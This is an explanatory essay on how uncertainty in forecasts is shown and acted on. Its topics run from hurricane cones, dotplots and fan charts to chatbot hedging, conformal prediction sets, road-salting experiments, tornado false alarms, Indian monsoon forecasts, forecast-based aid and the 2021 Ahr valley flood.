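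Many people read the hurricane forecast cone as a map of the danger zone and assume that places outside it are safe. In 2007, Kenneth Broad and colleagues described such misreadings in Florida during the 2004 hurricane season, including too much attention to the line down the middle. The cone widens only because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, but other people think it shows the storm growing.

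Forecasters can replace the cone with a set of possible storm tracks, like the members of an ensemble. Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr compared the two displays in experiments published in 2017. People who saw the tracks were less likely to misread the display as showing that the storm would grow. But they expected more damage at a place if a track crossed it, even though the tracks were only a sample and another sample would have crossed other places.

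In 2016, Matthew Kay and colleagues tested a different display, the *quantile dotplot*, for forecasts of when a bus will arrive. It shows a forecast as a small number of dots of equal probability along a time axis. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so if two lie to the left of the time you would reach the stop, there is a 10% chance that the bus will have gone. You can count dots instead of judging the area under a curve. People's estimates varied less with dotplots than with smooth curves, by a factor of about 1.15.

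Michael Fernandes, Kay and others followed that reading test in 2018 with a test of decisions, in which people earned money according to when they chose to leave for the bus. People who saw 50 dots earned on average 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would have earned, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time, and their choices were more consistent. People who saw a written probability did less well, and their results depended on which probability the researchers put into words. Dots let people find the probability for whichever threshold matters to them.

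Dotplots suit one quantity at a time, and the bus riders made the same kind of decision repeatedly. It's harder to say how well dotplots would work for a single forecast of next year's inflation.

The Bank of England has shown that forecast as a *fan chart* since 1996. Shaded bands spread out from the latest figure, and the whole fan is meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop the charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, gave little information that the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead, showing what could go wrong with the main forecast and how interest rates might respond.

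The Bank committed to acting on his recommendations. Its May 2025 report set out two scenarios alongside the main forecast, one with weaker demand and the other with more persistent inflation. A household can follow a story about persistent inflation more easily than a shaded band. But a fan chart shows how likely the Bank thinks the extremes are, which a scenario doesn't do unless the Bank adds a probability. Without one, a scenario can't be scored against outcomes, whereas it's easy to check how often outcomes fell within the bands over twenty years of fan charts.

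### When a chatbot hedges

Language models usually answer questions in sentences, without dots or ranges to show uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can judge a model's uncertainty from those sentences. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, showed people the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the example they use to explain the method, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

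The study had 301 American participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants overestimated that accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

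In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging its overall accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This is encouraging because it means that people listen to hedges, but an unfounded "I'm fairly sure" would presumably influence them just as much. The researchers chose wording to fit the token probabilities, whereas a chatbot normally generates its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the confidence models state in words was much further from their accuracy than their token probabilities were.

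In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. The improvement seems to have come from people following fewer of the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

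Here trust fell but decisions improved. A company that judged its chatbot by how much users trusted it would have removed the hedge. In the BBC experiment, unchanged trust counted as a success, which is reasonable for official statistics because the statisticians had earned that trust. When a system is often wrong, a good hedge should somewhat reduce people's trust in it.

A hedge can also do harm if it appears on the wrong answers. Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user working alone is right half the time. If she always follows the system, she gets 80 right. Now suppose it hedges on 30 answers, and she ignores those and decides for herself:

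| Where the 30 hedges fall | Right answers she follows | Right answers of her own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80 | – | 80 |
| At random | 56 | 15 | 71 |
| On all 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 70 | 15 | 85 |

Random hedges leave a user worse off than no hedges. To know when to rely on the system, she needs discrimination, meaning hedges that fall mostly on the wrong answers. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster in a rainy town can be calibrated by giving the town's average chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

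### Showing several answers instead of one

An AI system can also show uncertainty by giving more than one answer. Conformal prediction works for categories as well as temperatures. For categories, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. The set may have a single label when uncertainty is low, and it grows as uncertainty increases.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered randomized trial with three tasks. People identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in Reddit comments, and what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, and some always saw the model's three most likely labels. The rest saw conformal sets, which the researchers tuned to contain the right label about as often as the sets of three did. Neither kind of set showed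 which label the model scored highest.

| Task | Labels to choose from | Average size of conformal set | Coverage, conformal | Coverage, always three | Model's first choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.7 | 94% | 95% | 83% |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.5 | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Names | 10 | 1.8 | 98% | 98% | 91% |

On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given sets of three, and the differences were unlikely to be due to chance. People given the sets weren't always faster than people given no help.

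Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people use the uncertainty conveyed by the size of the set. That may be so, but the conformal sets were also shorter on average, and someone who picks at random from two labels will be right more often than someone who picks at random from three, even if they ignore uncertainty. The study also gave participants 20 practice examples and the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what a large set meant, but few doctors or planners get feedback like that.

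An organization that already has the model would also want to compare the accuracy of people using the sets with that of the model's first choice alone. On the naming task, a person using the sets would have to be right more than 91% of the time to do better than the model alone.

The coverage figure that participants saw next to each set can mislead. Suppose 70% of a system's sets have one label and contain the right answer 97% of the time, while the rest are larger and contain it only 87% of the time. Overall coverage is then 94%. A user who sees "94%" beside every set will trust the larger sets too much, and those are the cases where she most needs help. Showing a separate figure for each set size would be more honest and just as easy.

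Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and others found in another preregistered experiment from 2024 that the benefit of conformal sets depends on the images. On easy images, people shown these sets did no better than people shown the model's top answer or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small, although their coverage guarantee doesn't hold for such images.

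*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use prediction sets, and that nobody should draw a general rule about the best level of coverage from a single experiment. Developers normally fix the coverage and accept whatever set size results. People making decisions may care more about a short list, so the paper suggests that developers could instead fix the size those people need and then get as much coverage as possible.

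A display of uncertainty can't reveal a difference that the model itself can't detect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published results on how well language models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions. In realistic tests, a right answer typically gets higher confidence than a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut errors to 5% of the answers it gives. It would then answer fewer than 40 out of 100 questions. Giving users both full answers and few errors requires a model that knows more or is better at recognizing what it doesn't know, because better wording or pictures can't supply either.

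## What do people do when a warning comes as a probability?

Someone can understand a forecast, trust it and still do nothing. Protection takes money or effort straight away, while the danger may never arrive. In an emergency, the people who see the forecast may also need someone else's permission or money before they can act.

### Salting the roads

Psychologists have used a computer game about icy roads to study how people choose between paying for protection and taking the risk. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) designed the original game for *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. The player looks after a town's roads and sees a forecast of each night's lowest temperature. Salting the roads costs $1,000, and leaving them unsalted brings a $6,000 fine if the temperature falls to freezing. By the cost-loss rule, the player should salt whenever the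 chance of freezing is at least one in six, or about 17%.

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) put their main finding in the title of their paper on the game, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes several such experiments in detail. In one, 304 students played through 120 virtual days and could win a few real dollars. Everyone saw the forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others got a recommendation from a decision aid that applied the 17% rule.

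LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so that luck didn't count. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads bare cost $6,000 times the chance of freezing. These are the results for students who started with the more accurate forecasts:

| Shown with the temperature | Expected cost per day above the best possible | Salted when the chance was 10–16% (unnecessary) | Didn't salt when the chance was 17–23% (too risky) |
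|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Seeing a probability removed about a third of the avoidable cost, but it didn't make the students follow the cost-loss rule. When the chance of freezing was just above the threshold, students who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted more often than students who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance presumably felt too small to spend money on. Only two of the 155 students who saw probabilities mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the fine when they described their strategy. Those who named a cut-off put it at about 31%, or 27 days in 100, on average.

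In half of the game, LeClerc doubled the typical forecast error but kept the forecast temperatures the same. A forecast of 35°F then carried a higher chance of freezing, and salting was the right choice every night. On a set of days when salting was right in both halves, students who saw probabilities salted more often when the errors were larger (72% of the time instead of 64%). The other students, who could see that the forecasts had become worse but not that the risk of freezing had risen, salted less often (58% instead of 63%).

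The benefit of probabilities disappeared among students who saw the bad forecasts first. Even after the forecasts improved, these students made worse decisions than the others and trusted the forecasts less.

The advice had surprisingly little effect. LeClerc found that students stopped following it after three days on average, even though following it every day would have given the lowest possible expected cost. In the more accurate half of the game, 25 of the 42 recommendations to salt came before nights that stayed above freezing. In a second experiment, some students read the mathematics behind the advice and others read a comparison with tossing a coin many times. Neither explanation raised trust or improved decisions.

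In a third experiment, students who saw both the advice and a probability made decisions with an expected cost of $1,034 to $1,054 a day, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only a temperature. But students who saw the advice and a percentage left the roads untreated on 60% of the days just above the threshold, compared with 55% for students who saw only a temperature. LeClerc's figures therefore give little support to his view that the advice prompts people to act on low probabilities, which is one reason he favors the combination.

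These students made the same choice dozens of times and learned the outcome immediately. A family deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane may face that choice only once in ten years, so the game is better evidence about routine decisions, such as a road manager's, than about evacuations.

### Crying wolf

A recommendation to salt the roads is a false alarm if the night turns out mild, but a calibrated 20% forecast of freezing is not, because it already implies that four out of five such nights will be mild. Forecasters worry that people who hear too many false alarms will stop responding, so they have a reason to warn less often.

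LeClerc tested this with 388 students, this time with a fine of $5,000, which made 20% the best threshold for salting. The decision aid recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group. Half of the students who received advice also saw the percentage. There were 18 freezing nights.

| Threshold for advice | False alarms among recommendations to salt | Freezing nights without a recommendation | Expected cost per day, advice only | Expected cost per day, advice and percentage |
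|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who received the most cautious advice without a percentage averaged $1,084, the same as students who saw only a temperature. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% slightly reduced false alarms but made no significant difference to students' decisions, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Adding the percentage at the 20% threshold saved about $59 a day and made students more likely to follow the advice.

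LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the experiment as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they called it "the first evidence of which we are aware for a significant cry wolf effect" in controlled weather decisions, though a moderate one. Yet Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, cite the same experiment as evidence against one. Both readings are fair, because very frequent false alarms did harm, but a forecaster already warning at the right threshold gained nothing by warning less.

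The evidence from real tornado warnings is less consistent. About three quarters of American warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. Longer notice reduced casualties by a similar amount. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to give longer notice, or by giving shorter notice to reduce false alarms.

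People in areas with many false alarms don't seem to know that they have many, although we would expect them to if lost trust explained those deaths. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning about what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were.

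Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and did not find that false alarms discouraged people from acting. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because they paid more attention to warnings in general. But the survey covered few places with reliable warnings for comparison. The average false-alarm ratio was 87% to 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm.

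The two surveys also relied on people's memories, and Trainor's respondents had less time to forget. Demuth, Lazrus and Morss call the evidence on tornado false alarms mixed, which seems right. The casualty records are hard to dismiss, but they may partly reflect differences between places. Tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be hard to escape, for reasons the statistics don't capture.

False alarms can also slow people down without stopping them. In Carnation, Washington, the emergency siren has gone off by mistake many times. One resident told Nautilus in 2025 that if she heard it again, she would probably panic briefly, then wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. If she eventually acted, a survey that asked only whether people took action would not record her delay.

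None of these field studies compared ordinary warnings with probabilities. The road game suggests that a probability would limit the damage from false alarms, because people can see that the forecaster never said the event was certain. Nobody has shown this for tornadoes, where people have minutes to decide and may not want to weigh a percentage.

### The same forecast as good and bad news

Indian farmers have weeks to act on a monsoon forecast. Crops can fail if they plant before the rains set in, and planting late shortens the growing season. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecast would change what farmers did. They randomly divided 250 villages into a group that received a forecast, a group offered insurance and a control group. The insurance payouts depended on when the monsoon arrived (NBER, *Weather Forecasts and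 Farming Practices in India*). EPIC (2025), an energy and climate institute at the University of Chicago, describes the trial as the first experimental evidence on a long-range monsoon forecast this accurate.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced the forecast for Telangana, in southern India. Its model gives a probability for each possible monsoon start date, and Global Issues' *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) reports that the researchers summarized these probabilities as a likely range of dates. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, the forecast arrives about 40 days before the rains. It had been right in each of the previous ten years, and about 73% of the time when researchers tested it on the past fifty. A method that is right 73% of the time has only about a 4% chance of being right ten years in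 a row. The forecast may have improved, but a farmer would have been unwise to treat its recent record as a guarantee.

A single forecast can lead two farmers to do opposite things. Suppose it predicts that the rains will start in mid-June. This is bad news for a farmer who expected them in the first week of June, but good news for a neighbor who expected them at the end of the month. If the first farmer cuts back and the second plants more, their average planting may not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that both had ignored the forecast.

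Burlig and colleagues therefore compared the forecast with what each farmer had expected beforehand. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* reports that farmers who received bad news cultivated about a fifth less land and substantially reduced some of their spending on inputs such as seed and fertilizer. A later version of the paper reports that good news increased both cultivation and spending on inputs.

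The farmers were thus combining the forecast with their own expectations, as decision theory says they should. They also acted weeks in advance on a range of dates, without a percentage for each date. The trial doesn't show whether a fuller statement of the uncertainty would have changed their choices.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain how they built the system. Every week, it estimated the chance that lasting rains would begin in each of the next four weeks, for squares of land about 200 kilometres across.

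The program sent farmers probabilities instead of planting advice because the right decision differs from farm to farm. A 30% chance that a dry spell will follow the first rains may be acceptable to a family with a salary from town, and too risky for a family that depends on the crop. A single message such as "don't plant yet" can't suit both. The researchers worked on the wording in focus groups with farmers.

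A forecast also has to improve on what farmers already know. Forecasts are usually compared with *climatology*, the historical pattern of the rains' start dates, which doesn't account for whether they have already begun this year. In one area of southern India, the rains begin in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. But they begin after 26 June in only about 21 or 22 years out of 100, so if they haven't started by then, the chance that they will begin in the next week is 42%. A farmer who relied on the 9% would be worse informed than one who had no forecast but had noticed that the rains hadn't started.

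Aitken and colleagues used this updated estimate as their baseline and found that AI models on their own didn't reliably beat it more than a week ahead. One of the models, from Google, was also overconfident before correction. The final system combines the baseline with rainfall forecasts from the Google model and ECMWF's AIFS, using weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast is. On past years, this improved the baseline's Brier score by about 15% one week ahead. The advantage shrank at longer range but lasted for four weeks, or three weeks in an older set of years the team had kept separate. The probabilities were well calibrated in both periods.

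In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early arrival as a signal to plant could have lost the crop. The system forecast the dry period, and its Brier score was about 20% better than climatology's. Much of that margin came from climatology doing badly because the year was unusual, while the system was about as accurate as it would be in an ordinary year.

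Some forecasts arrived too late to be useful. The program kept sending them until the India Meteorological Department had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of a square, but the department defines the monsoon's arrival differently from the definition based on rain for crops. In seven squares, lasting rains had begun before any forecast went out. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after the rains had begun. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the accuracy figures, which is reasonable for judging the model but not for judging how useful the program was to farmers.

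According to the Indian government, between 31% and 52% of farmers in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had changed their decisions after receiving the forecasts, mostly about land preparation and sowing time. This is encouraging, but respondents may have wanted to please the caller. The surveys also had no control group, and farmers often change their plans during a season for other reasons.

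Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better measure of a forecast's value than harvests or profits. Suppose one kind of seed yields 100 in a good year and 20 in a drought, and a hardier kind yields 70 in either. If the chance of drought is 30%, the first kind has the higher average yield, 76 against 70. A farmer whose family would go hungry on 20 may still sensibly choose the second. If the drought doesn't come, a trial that year would show that using the forecast had reduced the farmer's harvest by 30. The forecast may still have been worth having, but only results from many seasons could show that.

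The argument works only if the forecasts are calibrated, include what farmers already know and are understood correctly. The last condition matters most here, because someone who misreads a forecast, as many people in Grand Forks did, may also change a decision, but for the worse. Researchers can't tell from a count of changed decisions whether farmers understood the forecast. They would have to ask farmers what they thought the message meant and, ideally, send it to only some villages. The team planned to publish its forecasts again during the 2026 season, which lets outsiders check their accuracy but not their effect on farming.

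### Money released by a forecast

A poor family may know that a flood is coming but be unable to afford food to store or a boat to move its animals. Aid normally arrives after the damage, once officials have assessed it and donors have responded. Under *forecast-based finance*, aid agencies and donors agree in advance on a forecast, a threshold, a list of actions and a budget. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the money is available at once, without a meeting about whether the forecast is certain enough.

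In 2020, Bangladesh had an arrangement to release aid money when flood forecasts for the Jamuna River crossed set thresholds. The first stage required a more than 50% chance of a flood of the size expected about once in five years. The second, about five days ahead, required a forecast from the country's flood centre that the water would rise well above the danger level. The forecasts crossed the thresholds in July, and the United Nations' emergency fund released about $5.2 million before the flood peaked. The World Food Programme used part of it to send about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households by mobile phone.

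A 2021 study by Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared households that received the cash with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer possessions and had taken on less high-cost debt. The researchers did not choose the recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their main comparison was also between cash and no cash. The same $53 might have done much of the same good if it had arrived a fortnight later, and the case for acting on a forecast depends on how much more it did by arriving early.

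Agencies call it "acting in vain" when they spend money early and no flood comes. How much this matters depends on what they bought. In an invented example, a dollar of aid does 3 units of good if it arrives before a flood, 2 if it arrives after one, and 1 if no flood comes. An agency that waits can always use the dollar after a flood, this year or later, for 2 units. If the chance of a flood is *p*, acting early is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so the agency should act when *p* is above 50%. If the dollar buys something that is useless without a flood, such as boat hire, acting early is worth only 3*p*, and the threshold rises to 67%.

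Cash is therefore a good choice when the forecast is uncertain, because families can spend it on food or debts whether or not the river floods, whereas the salt in the road game had no other use.

If the forecasts are calibrated, an agency that acts at a 50% threshold should act in vain less than half the time. Floods of this size come only about once in five years, so checking this will take decades. Agencies have to rely mostly on testing the forecasts against past floods, and donors have to accept in advance that some payments will look like mistakes. An agency that abandoned its threshold after one dry year would be doing what the students did when they gave up on the advice after three days.

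### The Ahr valley

On the night of 14 July 2021, a flood killed about 135 people in the valley of the Ahr, a small river in western Germany. From 10 July, the European Flood Awareness System had warned German authorities that flooding was likely in the Rhine basin, although these early notices didn't single out the Ahr. Germany's weather service had also issued its highest level of warning for heavy rain.

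The river forecasts were less steady. On the afternoon of 14 July, the state environment agency forecast a level of more than 5 metres at the village of Altenahr, where the gauge's previous record was 3.71 metres, in 2016. Early in the evening the agency lowered its forecast to about 4 metres, then later raised it to nearly 7. The flood then destroyed the gauge. Later estimates put the peak at about 10 metres.

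The forecast was badly wrong about the size of the flood, but even the lowest figure that evening was above the record, which should have been enough to start moving people who lived beside the river. The forecast's temporary drop to 4 metres probably encouraged officials to wait. The drop might have looked less reassuring if they had seen a range of possible levels that still included 5 metres or more.

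The district administration was responsible for ordering an evacuation. It did so shortly after 11 p.m., and only for people within 50 metres of the river. By then, people upstream were already trapped on their roofs.

A state parliament inquiry ended in 2024. Its majority placed the main responsibility on the head of the district, who had handed management of the emergency to another official, and also criticized the state authority that supervised civil protection. Opposition parties put more of the blame on state ministers. Prosecutors had closed their investigation of the district head earlier that year. They accepted that the district's emergency organization had serious faults, but said they couldn't prove that different decisions would have saved particular lives. They also considered the flood beyond anything people there could have imagined.

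Floods in 1804 and 1910 had killed dozens of people in the same valley. The official flood maps left both out because they relied on gauge measurements that began in the 1940s. Anyone who checked the maps to see whether their house was safe was relying on a record that looked complete but lacked the two most important floods.

Annegret Thieken and colleagues surveyed 1,315 people affected by the 2021 floods in the Ahr's state, Rhineland-Palatinate, and neighboring North Rhine-Westphalia. In Rhineland-Palatinate, 29% said they had received no warning. Across the two states, 85% of those who had been warned did not expect very severe flooding, and 46% said they hadn't known what to do. A better forecast would not have reached the people who received no warning. For those who were warned, the wording mattered more than the probability. A level of 5 metres means little to someone who doesn't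 know whether water that high would reach the bedroom, and a percentage would not have told them either.

People in Sinzig, further down the valley, had time to act. The water reached a home for people with disabilities there at about 2.30 in the morning, hours after it had wrecked villages upstream, and twelve residents drowned on the ground floor. The home was more than 200 metres from the river, well outside the strip that the district had told people to leave. Its residents depended on other people to move them, and those people needed a clear instruction to do it in time.
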